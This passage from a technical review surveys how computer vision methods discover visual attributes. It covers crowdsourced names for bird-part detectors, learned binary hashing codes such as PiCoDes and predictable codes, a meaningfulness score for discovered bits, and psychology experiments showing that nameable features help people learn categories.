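| Spotted wing | 67.2% |
| White crown | 61.7% |
| Orange leg | 60.3% |

Every detector did better than chance, but some were less reliable than their names suggest. If one bird in ten had orange legs and the detector were right 60.3% of the time both for birds with them and for birds without them, only about one in seven of the birds it labeled "orange leg" would have orange legs. Under the same assumptions, the figure for "red eye" would be just over one in three.

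The high score for "red eye" is surprising because an eye is so small. If only a few of the species have red eyes, the detector may have learned something else about their heads. Testing it on red-eyed species outside the training set would help show whether it did.

### Words missing from the experts' list

The workers also named attributes that Duan and colleagues could not find on the experts' list, including "sharp bill" and "long/thin leg". The copy of the list that jayelm (2019) posted on GitHub has only colours for legs, although it includes "long-legged-like" as a body shape. "Sharp bill" is less novel, since the list already has bills shaped like a dagger or a needle. A worker who didn't know the specialist terms may have described these shapes in everyday words.

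People also produce such words when no program highlights the region for them. Maji, in *Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes*, asked online workers to describe the differences between pairs of bird photographs. The workers often mentioned the shape of the beak, and one contrasted a short leg with a long one. But their descriptions covered only 6 of the 12 parts on the experts' list, and missed the crown and the nape. The workers in Duan and colleagues' study did name a "white crown" and a "white nape", perhaps because highlighting the back of the neck prompts people to find a word for it.

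Maji objects that Duan's method depends on a feature space in which good splits are easy to find. The choice of regions also limits the method. Duan (2014), in *Conditional Random Field Models for Structured Visual Object Recognition*, reports that segmentation often fails on cars, because the whole body of a blue car becomes one large region and the wheels may disappear with the background, so Duan used a different method for vehicles. Even on birds, a candidate made of one region per image can't directly express a relation between two parts, such as the listed attribute "bill length longer than head".

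### Beyond ten species

Duan and colleagues never tested more than ten species at once. The full bird dataset has 200 species, which form 19,900 pairs. With five candidates per pair and ten workers per candidate, collecting every answer in advance would take 995,000 responses. A live system would need far fewer, because it would collect responses only for the pairs it currently confuses.

Because the groups are small, the results don't show how the vocabulary would grow for larger ones. Attributes such as "white belly" might separate many pairs, so the number of names needed would level off. Or the last pairs might be the hardest to put into words, since Wah and colleagues describe some of the dataset's species as nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers. The ten hardest birds test this only partly, because Duan and colleagues chose them for a whole-image classifier's poor performance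 on them, and people may not find the same birds hard to tell apart.

A language model can now replace the workers, which removes most of the cost. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected units that were active more often for one species than for its genus as a whole, boxed the matching regions, and used a model that processes both images and text to describe them. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images of insects and related animals. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions from each version of the method.

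The descriptions can still miss what separates the species. In two of Pahuja and colleagues' examples, the model gives spiders from different genera the same description: "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented."

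## Predictable binary codes

A program can search for similar photographs without naming their attributes. It needs only a short description of each image, such as a binary code, that takes little space to store and can be compared quickly. At 64 bits per image, the codes for 250 million images take up only 2 gigabytes. Each bit comes from a learned split, so the bits are attributes in the broad sense, even if nobody names them.

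Most research on such codes is called hashing. Hashing is meant to save storage and computing time without losing accuracy, while attribute discovery is meant to produce bits that each indicate whether a visual property is present (Liu, Wiliem and colleagues, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?*, 2016).

The 2012 method of Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth served both purposes. Farhadi and Forsyth had also worked on the random class splits of 2009, which put all the training images of a class on the same side. The 2012 method instead gave each image its own code. Images of the same class should usually have similar codes, but an unusual image can have a different code if its appearance supports one strongly enough.

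### When a bit is predictable

*Predictable Dual-View Hashing* (Rastegari, Choi and colleagues, 2013) calls a bit predictable if its value for one image can be guessed from the same bit of the image's nearest neighbours. A boundary that cuts through a dense cluster makes a bit unpredictable because it gives different values to almost identical images. The method therefore looks for wide margins, so that boundaries run through empty regions. *Comparing apples to apples in the evaluation of binary coding methods* (Rastegari, Fakhraei and colleagues, 2014) describes the same idea in terms of hyperplanes, saying that moving a predictable bit's hyperplane slightly should not change the bit for any image.

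Predictability should help somewhat with naming, because people will struggle to name the difference between two groups if near-copies of the same photograph appear in both. But "near" here means near in the feature space, and a split can have a wide margin there without matching any word, as split B does in the six-animal example.

Predictability can also conflict with discrimination when classes look alike, much as learnability conflicted with separability in Yu and colleagues' matrix.

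### The objective, term by term

One way to write the combined aim uses the same margin constraint as the 2013 paper. The program has to minimise

Σ_same d(cᵢ, cⱼ) − γ Σ_diff d(cᵢ, cⱼ) + λ Σₛ ‖wₛ‖² + *C* Σᵢₛ ξᵢₛ

subject to cᵢₛ fₛ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢₛ and ξᵢₛ ≥ 0

Here cᵢ is the code of image *i*, and cᵢₛ is its *s*-th bit, either +1 or −1. The Hamming distance *d* is the number of bits in which two codes differ.

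- The first sum covers pairs of images from the same class. It makes disagreement within a class costly.
- The second sum covers pairs from different classes. Its minus sign rewards codes that keep the classes apart, and γ sets the size of the reward.
- The third sum makes the margins wide. Bit *s* has the hyperplane fₛ(*x*) = 0 and a margin of 2/‖wₛ‖.
- The last sum is the usual soft-margin penalty for images that intrude into a margin or past it.

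The first two sums let class membership influence the codes without fixing them. Two leopards can have different codes, but each bit that differs adds to the total. The program still assigns them different codes if doing so reduces the other terms by more.

The weights must be chosen carefully because pairs from different classes vastly outnumber pairs from the same class. The 2014 paper reports that Rastegari and colleagues used 1,000 classes with 20 images each for their ImageNet test, which gives 190,000 pairs within classes and 199.8 million between them. If γ were 1, the second sum could easily outweigh the first.

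### Alternating between codes and boundaries

The program can't solve for the codes and the hyperplanes separately. It needs the codes as labels to train the hyperplanes, and the hyperplanes determine the codes. Choi, Rastegari and colleagues, in *Adding Unlabeled Samples to Categories by Learned Attributes* (2013), describe the 2012 solution as an iterative algorithm that preserves both the traits of each class and visual similarity. The two-view paper of the same year sets out its own alternating steps in full. With class labels in place of a second view, such a procedure looks like this:

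1. Give every image a starting code.
2. For each bit, train a linear support vector machine, using the images' current values of that bit as the labels.
3. Replace each image's code with the outputs of these classifiers.
4. Adjust the codes so that images of the same class agree more often and images of different classes agree less often.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the codes settle.

A new photograph needs no class label. The program computes which side of each hyperplane it falls on, and those answers are its code.

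Class labels make training easier and the codes more discriminative. In 2014, Rastegari and colleagues showed that without class labels, when each image is labeled by the side of the boundary it falls on, finding the widest margin becomes a combinatorial problem that is impractical to solve directly.

The alternating steps don't guarantee the best possible solution. Rastegari and colleagues say this about their two-view method, but they found that its results depended little on the starting values. Two runs could also produce equally accurate codes made up of different splits, which complicates naming the bits.

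### A black leopard

Suppose the program has to learn two bits from four photographs. Two show leopards, one spotted and one black, and two show gorillas. Each photograph has one measurement for body shape and one for brightness.

| Photograph | Shape | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted leopard | 7 | 7 |
| Black leopard | 6 | 3 |
| First gorilla | 2 | 2 |
| Second gorilla | 1 | 1 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the first bit uses only shape and the second uses only brightness. (If the second bit could also use shape, it could easily separate the leopards from the gorillas, but it would repeat the first bit.) No image may fall inside a margin.

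The first bit is easy. A boundary at 4 separates the leopards from the gorillas, with an empty band from 2 to 6.

The program has two options for the second bit. It can give the black leopard the same value as the spotted one, which requires a boundary at 2.5, between the black leopard and the first gorilla. The empty band is then only 1 wide, so ‖*w*‖ is 2 and ‖*w*‖² is 4. Or it can give the black leopard the gorillas' value and put the boundary at 5. The band is then 4 wide, so ‖*w*‖ is 0.5 and ‖*w*‖² is 0.25.

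With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the costs of the second bit are:

| Term | Black leopard takes its class's bit | Black leopard differs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements within a class | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreements between classes, times −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Margin term | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2 | 0.25 |

Letting the black leopard differ from its class gives a lower total, because it raises the class terms by 2 but lowers the margin term by 3.75. With λ at 0.5, the total would be 0 if the black leopard followed its class and 0.125 if it differed, so the program would make it follow.

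The wider margin makes the values of new photographs less sensitive to small changes in brightness. With the boundary at 2.5, the first gorilla would get the leopards' value if slightly better light raised its brightness from 2 to 2.6. With the boundary at 5, its brightness would have to more than double before its value changed.

In the solution with the lower objective value, the codes are (+1, +1) for the spotted leopard, (+1, −1) for the black leopard and (−1, −1) for both gorillas. The black leopard's code is one bit away from both the spotted leopard's and the gorillas', so Hamming distance alone is not enough to group it with one or the other. A linear classifier trained on the codes can separate leopards from gorillas by giving the first bit more weight. Rastegari and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on their codes.

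The alternating procedure can find this solution because the margins used in practice are soft. Suppose step 2 starts with the black leopard labelled like the spotted one, with a weight of 1 on ‖*w*‖² and a penalty of 0.5 per unit of intrusion into the margin. The support vector machine then puts its boundary at 4. The black leopard falls on the dark side, which counts as an error, but the wider margin outweighs the penalty. Step 3 then gives the leopard the dark value, which step 4 may change back, depending on the weights.

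People could easily name the second bit "light or dark" if the boundary is at 5. If it is at 2.5, the black leopard counts as light and the gorillas, which are almost the same shade, count as dark. Parikh and Grauman's procedure would have forced the boundary at 2.5, because it moves each whole class to one side before training the final boundary. A soft pull may therefore produce splits that are easier to name, but this would need testing with people.

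### PiCoDes: training the bits with the classifiers

A year earlier, in *PICODES*, Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon had taken a more direct approach to producing useful bits. They wanted users to be able to search a large collection for any kind of object by supplying a few example pictures. The program would have to compute and store the codes before knowing which classes users would search for.

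Their complaint about earlier attribute systems was that researchers trained each attribute separately and then found that the set "just so happen[ed]" to work as input to a classifier. PiCoDes trains the bits and the class classifiers together. It minimises

Σₖ { ½‖uₖ‖² + (λ/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢₖ (uₖ · h(xᵢ) + βₖ) ) }

Here h(xᵢ) is the code of image *i*, with each bit now written as 0 or 1. The vector uₖ and the number βₖ are the parameters of a linear classifier for class *k*, whose only input is the code. The label yᵢₖ is +1 if the image belongs to class *k* and −1 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of images. The loss ℓ(*z*) is 0 if *z* is at least 1, and 1 − *z* otherwise, so every class decision that is wrong or only narrowly right adds to the total loss.

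The program again alternates between two steps. It trains the class classifiers as ordinary support vector machines with the bits fixed, then fixes the classifiers and updates the bits one at a time. To update a bit, it compares each image's total loss with the bit on and with it off. If the loss is 0.2 with the bit on and 0.9 with it off, the bit should be on for that image, and the image has a weight of 0.7. If the loss is the same either way, the weight is zero and the bit can take either value. The program then trains a new boundary for the bit that keeps the total weight of misclassified images low.

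In PiCoDes, an image can therefore also differ from the rest of its class, in any bit that isn't needed to classify it correctly. In the 2012 method, by contrast, the black leopard differs because a wide margin improves the objective more than agreement with its class does. The PiCoDes objective has no separate term for the margin of each bit.

Bergamo and colleagues also tried training with smooth values between 0 and 1 and rounding them to bits afterwards. The resulting codes performed much worse than those trained as bits throughout.

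### Unnamed bits against class names

The main alternative to PiCoDes was a code made of "classemes". Each bit of a classeme code is the output of a classifier for one known class, so every bit has a name, though it names a class rather than a property. Bergamo and colleagues trained both kinds of code on 2,659 ImageNet classes, using the same low-level features and 30 images per class. They removed any class whose name matched a class in the test data.

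The test used Caltech-256, a collection of images of 256 kinds of object. The program learned each class from ten images, and random guessing would have been right 0.4% of the time. PiCoDes was more accurate than classemes at every code length from 128 to 2,048 bits. Even when classemes had five times as many training images, PiCoDes scored 22.4% at 512 bits and classemes scored 20.4%.

Both codes had the same number of bits, so the unnamed code's better result did not come from having more of them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names, because the program trained the PiCoDes bits to work together, while it trained the classemes separately and then chose a subset. Named bits trained or chosen jointly from a larger pool might have closed the two-point gap. Class names are also a restrictive vocabulary. A bit for "furry" could help to recognise many new animals, whereas a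 bit for one breed of dog may help with only a few.

### Caltech-256 and ImageNet

With 2,048 bits, PiCoDes reached 30.5% accuracy on Caltech-256. The best classifier of the time, LP-β, reached 29.7% with the same low-level features, but it needed more than 23 kilobytes per image, compared with 256 bytes for PiCoDes. The codes for the 150,000 test images of ILSVRC2010, an ImageNet benchmark with 1,000 classes, took up 36 megabytes. A search took about a second, including the time to learn the new class, and more than 38% of the top-ranked images were correct.

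Rastegari and colleagues reported in 2012 that their method matched the best results on Caltech-256 with codes of only 128 bits and exceeded them with longer codes. They also reported that it outperformed the leading binary-code methods on ImageNet.

The 2012 method and PiCoDes had different tasks, so the 2012 codes were not necessarily 16 times as efficient. PiCoDes had to represent classes that were absent when the program learned the bits. The 2012 method used the class labels of its training images to learn codes that preserved the accuracy of the original features. A code tailored to known classes can be shorter because it needs to keep only the differences between them.

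Deep networks have long since surpassed these accuracies, but the results show that a few hundred or a few thousand learned splits could replace a much larger description. Most of the bits had no name at the time.

### What the authors claimed about attributes

The 2012 paper has "attribute discovery" in its title, but its abstract makes the more limited claim that the codes "can discover a discriminative set of attributes", meaning attributes that help tell classes apart. That claim doesn't cover what share of the bits people could name. A year later, Choi and colleagues, who included both Rastegari and Farhadi, described the same attributes as "not necessarily semantic".

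Both statements are consistent with the bits being nameable. In the example above, a bit that the program chose for its margin turned out to be "light or dark", and the real codes may have contained many bits like it. In 2016 Liu and colleagues still listed whether automatically discovered bits are meaningful as an open question, and their work on it included a user study.

For six bits of a 128-bit code, Bergamo and colleagues showed the ten images with the highest values and the ten with the lowest. They gave the bits no names and described what PiCoDes learns as "abstract categories". Six bits are too few to estimate how many of the 128 had a recognisable meaning, particularly without knowing how the authors selected them.

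Choi and colleagues used the 2012 bits to find more training examples in a large pool of unlabelled images. They started with ten labelled images for each of 11 classes, including oranges, acorns and Dalmatians. Their program learned a 400-bit code from 93 similar classes, then picked images from the pool that shared many discriminative bits with the labelled ones. The picked images didn't have to belong to the right class, as long as they helped the classifier.

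Mean average precision over the 11 classes rose from 30.3% with only the labelled images to 37.9%. It reached 39.4% when the program also looked for images that resembled individual examples, such as a halved orange. Average precision for dalmatians rose from 43.8% to 54.4% and then 57.2%, but it did not improve for greyhounds.

Choi and colleagues describe the images picked for the Dalmatian class as sharing traits such as "dotted" and "four legged". These words describe a group of images that the program chose by a weighted combination of 400 bits, and are not necessarily names for individual bits. There may have been a single bit for spots, or the information may have been spread over dozens of bits that nobody could have named individually.

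### Should the bits be independent?

Many hashing methods require the bits to be uncorrelated, a requirement that Rastegari and colleagues argued in 2014 is too strict. Its purpose is to keep bits from repeating one another's information, which seems sensible for short codes and for attribute vocabularies. But if the code has fewer bits than the feature space has dimensions, uncorrelated bits need perpendicular hyperplanes that pass through the mean of the data. Each bit then divides the images into two nearly equal groups. If the images form clusters that don't line up with these boundaries, some hyperplanes will cut through a cluster.

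Rastegari and colleagues tested this with locality-sensitive hashing, a method that draws its hyperplanes at random. Published comparisons had often made all the random hyperplanes pass through the centre of the data. When they also shifted each hyperplane by a random amount, the random codes outperformed the learned ones at long code lengths, even though their bits were more correlated. A similar shift also improved iterative quantization, a learned method. These tests measured how well the codes preserved nearest neighbours and did not measure class recognition.

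Ordinary attributes are often correlated, as wheels and metal are in a-Pascal, and many are rare. A method that requires uncorrelated bits that each split the collection in half would have trouble finding "striped" where few animals have stripes. Predictable bits can be correlated and uneven, so they can match more of the properties that people have words for.

The success of random hyperplanes also shows that a binary code can be useful even if none of its bits can be named. A random hyperplane is not selected for anything, so there is no reason to expect it to have a name. But a few hundred of them can describe an image well, because two similar images will be on the same side of most of them.

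### Bits shared by pictures and words

*Predictable Dual-View Hashing* replaces class labels with a second description of the same image, such as a sentence. The program learns one set of hyperplanes for the pictures and another for the text, and both should give the same code. It trains the picture hyperplane for each bit using the values from the text as labels, then does the reverse. A bit survives this process only if the program can predict it from both descriptions.

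Rastegari and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 photographs with five sentences each, and to the SUN Attribute collection, where the labelled attributes served as the second description. For codes of 16 to 256 bits, the picture and text codes differed in about a tenth of their bits.

The SUN experiment offered an unusually easy way to find out what the bits meant, because every bit has a boundary in a space whose dimensions already have names. If a bit gave large weights to "vegetation" and "leaves" and almost no weight to anything else, its name would be obvious. If the weights were spread over 60 attributes, the bit could still be described exactly in words, but not briefly. The experiments instead tested whether the two codes agreed and whether a query returned images of the right category, which are both properties of the whole code.

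### Codes from deep networks

Farhadi returned to short codes in 2021 with a two-phase method for deep networks, which Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues describe in *LLC*. The program first learns a code for each class while it trains a network to recognise the classes. It then fixes those codes and trains the network to produce the right code for each image, treating each bit as a separate yes-or-no question.

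The second phase departs from the 2012 idea by giving every training image its class's code as the target, so a black leopard has the same target bits as a spotted one. A deep network can meet this constraint more easily, because training can change its features until the two images produce similar inputs to the final layer. The 2012 method had fixed features and could only move its boundaries.

With 20 bits, the network classified 74.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77% for the same type of network without the restriction. Distinguishing 1,000 classes takes at least 10 bits, so 20 is only twice the minimum. With 30 bits, accuracy rose to 75.1%.

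Kusupati and colleagues also trained the network on random class codes, in which each bit divides the 1,000 classes arbitrarily, and accuracy was still 66.9%. Learned codes are clearly better, but a deep network can evidently learn to predict many splits that have no visual basis. Predictability was a real restriction with Gist and colour histograms, because a boundary needed a gap in these hand-designed features. If a network can create the gap itself, a wide margin is weaker evidence that the split follows anything people would notice.

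Kusupati and colleagues arranged 50 ImageNet classes in a tree by the similarity of their codes. The tree separated birds from amphibians and put lizards near crocodiles. This shows that related classes have similar codes, but the tree uses all 20 bits at once. As with random hyperplanes, the distances between codes can be sensible even if no individual bit has a meaning.

*LLC* learns from class labels, but other recent methods learn codes without them. *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026) reports that its binary codes capture "semantic factors reusable across classes", which is close to the usual definition of an attribute. But reuse across classes is not enough to make a factor nameable. Split B, for example, applied equally to leopards, zebras and polar bears.

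## Measuring how many discovered attributes mean something to people

Neither Bergamo and colleagues nor Rastegari and colleagues counted how many of the bits in their codes meant something to people. Liu and colleagues did this in 2016 for both codes and four others. Because a user study is slow to repeat for every new method, they also designed a meaningfulness score that a computer can calculate. It measures how close a set of discovered attributes comes to the human-labelled attributes in a dataset.

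### Distance from the labelled attributes

Parikh and Grauman's nameability model represented a split by the weights of its hyperplane, so it could compare splits only within one feature space. Liu and colleagues instead represent an attribute as a vector of *N* numbers, one for each of *N* test images, with +1 where the attribute is present and −1 where it is absent. Human labels fit this format too, so a program can compare them directly with the output of any method.

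Suppose there is one image of each of the six animals from the earlier example. People have labelled two attributes, and an algorithm has discovered two splits:

| Attribute | Leopard | Dalmatian | Giraffe | Zebra | Polar bear | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted" (labelled) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Striped" (labelled) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Split B (discovered) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
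| Split C (discovered) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Split C has an obvious description, "spotted or striped", and split B has none. The basic distance from a discovered attribute *z* to the labelled ones is

minᵣ ‖*Ar* − *z*‖²

where each column of *A* is a labelled attribute and *r* is a list of weights. The program looks for the weighted mixture of labelled attributes that comes closest to *z*, and the distance is the squared error that remains. Liu and colleagues compare this to making secondary colours from primary ones.

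With unrestricted weights, the test can be too easy. For example, six independent labelled attributes could reproduce any split of six images exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore use two restricted versions.

In the convex-hull version, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The best mixture for split C is three quarters "spotted" and one quarter "striped", which leaves a squared error of 3. The best mixture for split B is one quarter "spotted" and three quarters "striped", which leaves an error of 7, so split C, the one with a description, is closer.

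The one-to-one version gives each discovered attribute a different labelled partner. The program pairs the discovered attribute and the labelled attribute that agree on the most images, sets them aside and repeats. Split C agrees with "spotted" on five of the six images, so they become partners. Split B is left with "striped", which it matches on four. This version penalises repeated attributes. If a code had 32 copies of "spotted", all of them would have a convex-hull distance of zero, but only one could have "spotted" as its partner.

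As published, neither version lets the program swap an attribute's two sides. A split with the spotted animals on the −1 side is as easy to name as "spotted", but its convex-hull error is 8, which is worse than split B's. This matters because the direction of a learned bit is often arbitrary. Bergamo and colleagues note that training fixes each of their bits only "up to sign". Trying every bit in both directions would solve the problem.

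### From a distance to a score

A distance of 7 means little by itself, so Liu and colleagues calibrate it with attributes that are certainly meaningful and others that are certainly not. They divide the labelled attributes into a reference set and a held-out set of *m*. They then add random attributes, whose values are noise, to the held-out set until its average distance from the reference set equals that of the discovered attributes. If this takes *g* random attributes, the score is

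100 × (1 − *g*/(*m* + *g*))

which is the percentage of human attributes in the mixture. Suppose *m* is 32. If 8 random attributes are enough to match the discovered set, the score is 80. If it takes 128, the score is 20.

Because the distances are averages, the score roughly measures how far a code is along the way from random attributes to human ones. On the SUN scenes, the convex-hull distance was 18.9 for random attributes, 12.8 for PiCoDes and 10.2 for held-out human attributes. PiCoDes were therefore (18.9 − 12.8)/(18.9 − 10.2), or about 70%, of the way to the human attributes. The one-to-one distances give about 71%. Liu and colleagues average the two versions and report a score of 71.5.

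They describe the score as related to the percentage of meaningful attributes in the set, but it isn't literally that percentage. If human attributes have an average distance of 10 and random ones 50, a code in which every bit has a distance of 18 scores 80, even though none of its bits is as close as the average human attribute.

The score is appealing because it is fast. One person would need more than five hours to judge 32 attributes from each of five methods, whereas the program took about 35 seconds per dataset.

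### What people recognised

To check the score, Liu and colleagues collected more than 100 responses from university staff and students in fields that included engineering, history and philosophy. Each response covered eight randomly chosen attributes. For each attribute, the participant saw images from both sides of the split and said whether they showed a consistent visual concept.

Only some of the methods use class labels. Spectral hashing, for instance, doesn't use them and tries to give neighbouring images similar codes. The object images in this table come from a-Pascal and a-Yahoo, and the scene images come from SUN. Every code has 32 bits.

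| Method | Uses class labels | Objects: people | Objects: score | Scenes: people | Scenes: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | no | 0% | 1.7 | 0% | 3.4 |
| Iterative quantization | no | 20% | 4.5 | 22% | 16.4 |
| Spectral hashing | no | 34% | 11.7 | 25% | 23.8 |
| Predictable codes | yes | 32% | 8.4 | 30% | 24.6 |
| Supervised hashing | yes | 60% | 38.9 | 25% | 23.0 |
| PiCoDes | yes | 71% | 63.3 | 43% | 71.5 |

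The random hyperplanes were the control that the 2011 study lacked. Participants recognised no attribute in them, so they weren't just finding meaning in any two groups of photographs.

Small differences in the table mean little. A hundred responses give 800 judgements, and if these were spread evenly over six methods and two datasets, each percentage would be based on about 67. The standard error of a figure near 30% would then be about 6 points. PiCoDes' lead over predictable codes on objects is far too large to be chance, but its 13-point lead on scenes is less certain. The differences between predictable codes and spectral hashing could easily be noise.

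The score ranks the methods in the same order as people did, apart from one tie. Liu and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to each dataset and report that the score accounts for 99% of the variation in people's answers on objects and 98% on scenes. Each curve has only six points, so this is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The curves also differ between datasets. A score of 8.4 goes with 32% on objects, while 16.4 goes with 22% on scenes. The score is therefore better for ranking methods on one dataset than for estimating how many bits people will recognise. The study did not test whether the score can identify which bits people will recognise.

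Liu and colleagues also adapted Parikh and Grauman's nameability predictor for the same task. It followed people's answers less closely, accounting for 64% of the variation on objects and 89% on scenes. On objects, it rated iterative quantization above spectral hashing, while people did the reverse. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the predictor was designed to learn from people's answers over many rounds and here received all the human labels at once.

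### Does training for classification make bits less meaningful?

PiCoDes is trained only for classification, yet people found more meaning in its bits than in any others. This is evidence against the idea that useful splits tend to be unnameable, which should make codes trained to separate classes hard to understand.

Bergamo and colleagues had compared PiCoDes with random hyperplanes and spectral hashing on Caltech-256, and PiCoDes was much more accurate at every code length. The most accurate of the three methods was therefore also the most meaningful, although accuracy and meaningfulness were measured on different images.

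Class labels don't guarantee meaningful attributes, however. Predictable codes and PiCoDes both use them, but on objects, people recognised 32% of the bits from predictable codes and 71% of those from PiCoDes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because PiCoDes learns its attributes individually, while the predictable-codes method learns the whole code at once and so puts more weight on separating the classes than on the meaning of each bit. They didn't test this explanation, and the methods differ less than it implies, since PiCoDes also trains its bits to work together.

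How the images were prepared may have contributed. Before running any method, Liu and colleagues expanded the features to three times their size and then compressed them, a step taken from PiCoDes. They call this step crucial for PiCoDes, but nobody checked whether other features would have suited the other methods better.

Spectral hashing, which uses no class labels, scored highest on the other two datasets, where Liu and colleagues calculated the score but did not ask people. It scored 80.7 on Animals with Attributes and 48.3 on videos of social events, compared with 70.5 and 36.8 for PiCoDes. Liu and colleagues did not ask people about the animals because they thought judging them required zoological knowledge. That seems overcautious, since most people can tell whether one group of animals is striped and the other isn't.

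These results are evidence against a simple trade-off in which every gain in classification makes the attributes less meaningful, but they don't rule out a trade-off within a single code. People saw no consistent concept in 29% of the PiCoDes bits on objects and 57% on scenes, and those may have been the bits that contributed most to accuracy. Testing this would require removing equal numbers of recognised and unrecognised bits separately and measuring how much accuracy falls in each case.

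### A yardstick made of existing words

The score is a circular measure of what people can understand because it treats closeness to the existing vocabulary as meaning. Suppose a bit separates sharp photographs from blurred ones, and the labelled list has no attribute for focus. Almost anyone could name the bit, but it would score badly. Combining labelled attributes adds properties such as "spotted or striped", but not properties unrelated to everything on the list.

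Some of the human labels would themselves fail the test. When Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct each a-Pascal attribute from the others, "occluded", "metal" and "3D boxy" were among the hardest. If an algorithm had discovered "occluded" and nobody had labelled it, it would have scored close to noise.

Liu and colleagues dealt with such attributes by always putting the 22 most independent ones in the reference set. This made the reference set more varied but left only the easier attributes in the held-out set. In a test with 16 attributes, the average distance of the held-out set fell from 18.3 to 12.1, while that of PiCoDes barely changed. The standard for discovered codes was therefore stricter. On objects, PiCoDes scored 63.3, down from 81.2 in the earlier version of the work, *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, and predictable codes scored 8.4,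 down from 19.8, although people's answers were the same in both versions.

The score may also favour attributes that are rarely present. On the SUN scenes, random attributes had an average one-to-one distance of 679 over 1,434 images. This is nearly half the images, so the published distance seems to count those on which two attributes disagree. Held-out human attributes disagreed with their partners on only 197 images, or about 14%, even though the partners were different attributes. Chance could explain much of this closeness. Two unrelated attributes that each apply to 7% of the images will disagree on only 13% of them, because both are absent from nearly all the rest.

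The random attributes were present in about half the images, so they had no such advantage. A code whose bits split the images evenly would also lack it. A fairer calibration would use random attributes that are as rare as the human ones. Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the participants, who judged pictures instead of counting agreements, ranked the methods in the same order.

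### Obviousness, agreement and consistency

The studies of discovered attributes have now used four measures of nameability, and a single split could pass some and fail others.

| Measure | What it tests | Does it need a shared word? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated obviousness (2011) | whether a property seems easy to see | no |
| Agreement on a word | whether people call it the same thing | yes |
| Judged consistency (2016) | whether the two groups show a consistent concept | no |
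| Meaningfulness score (2016) | whether it resembles labelled attributes | yes, from an existing list |

People can judge an attribute to be consistent, or rate it as obvious, without agreeing on a name for it. The 71% for PiCoDes is therefore the share of bits that people found understandable, and the share with an agreed name could be much lower.

Psychologists who study naming usually measure agreement, though Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, write that there is no single accepted method. They describe two. Modal agreement is the share of people who give the most common name. Simpson's diversity index also takes the other answers into account:

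*D* = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of people who gave name *i*, so *D* is the probability that two answers picked at random are the same. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", modal agreement is 0.6 and *D* is 0.47. If those four each give a different name instead, modal agreement is still 0.6, but *D* falls to 0.33.

Agreement on a name can be low even when each person finds the thing easy to name. One person may immediately say "handbag" and another "purse". Zettersten and Lupyan report that such cases are uncommon, and that group agreement strongly predicts how easily individuals can name something.

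What counts as high agreement depends on the subject. In their experiments, about 82% of people agreed on the name of an easy colour, but only 5% to 15% agreed on the name of a hard one. Shapes have a wider range of possible names, and even the "easy" set averaged only 29.5% agreement. Agreement was roughly the same for the subtlest splits in Parikh and Grauman's study, where about 6 workers in 20 used the same word. A fixed cut-off for nameability would therefore be hard to justify across colours, shapes and scenes.

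### How names help people learn categories

So far, a "useful" attribute has meant one that improves a classifier. Zettersten and Lupyan tested whether names make features more useful to people. Participants learned to sort circles with three coloured slices into two categories, and one slice always determined the category. Some participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange. Others saw colours that people name in many different ways, including one that some called "grey" and others "light dusty rose". The rule was equally simple in both conditions.

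The researchers chose the colours from nearly three million answers in an online naming survey. In two of the colour experiments, each person learned both easy and hard categories. The last three experiments used shapes.

| Features | Participants | Accuracy, easy to name | Accuracy, hard to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | 84.0% | 67.7% |
| Colours, different deciding pair | 50 | 82.7% | 75.0% |
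| Colours, each person learning both | 39 | 76.3% | 61.9% |
| New colours, each person learning both | 39 | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| Random polygons, three per circle | 48 | 85.9% | 68.3% |
| Random polygons, two per circle | 120 | 81.5% | 66.3% |
| Tangrams, upright or rotated | 119 | 72.2% | 64.4% |

People did better with nameable features in all seven experiments. They still learned from the others, since guessing between two categories would give 50%.

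Colours that are easy to name might also be easier to tell apart, so for the fourth experiment Zettersten and Lupyan chose a new set in which the hard-to-name colours were at least about as distinct as the easy ones. The tangram experiment controlled for more by showing both groups the same figures, made of simple geometric pieces, but rotating them for one group. When one figure was upright, 36.4% of people called it a "camel", while the most common name for the rotated version had 4.5% agreement. The effect was smaller in this experiment, at 0.46 standard deviations compared with about 1 in most of the others. The difference in nameability was also smaller than for the polygons.

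An upright camel is more meaningful than a rotated one as well as easier to name, so rotation doesn't isolate the effect of having a word. Zettersten and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't rule out meaningfulness as the cause, though they cite evidence that meaningful features don't always help and can bring in irrelevant knowledge. They also repeated one of the colour experiments with a mild verbal distraction, and the advantage of nameable colours did not shrink. The distraction may have been too weak, or people may benefit from having learned the words earlier without using them during the task.

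Other experiments found that nameability affects how people learn. In *The Effects of Feature Verbalizablity on Category Learning*, Brashears and Minda used a video game and found that people were more likely to sort by a rule when the features were easy to describe. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports a nameability effect of 1.06 standard deviations in 90 adults and 0.57 in 97 children aged four to six by the end of training. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words were better at learning the categories with hard-to-name colours.

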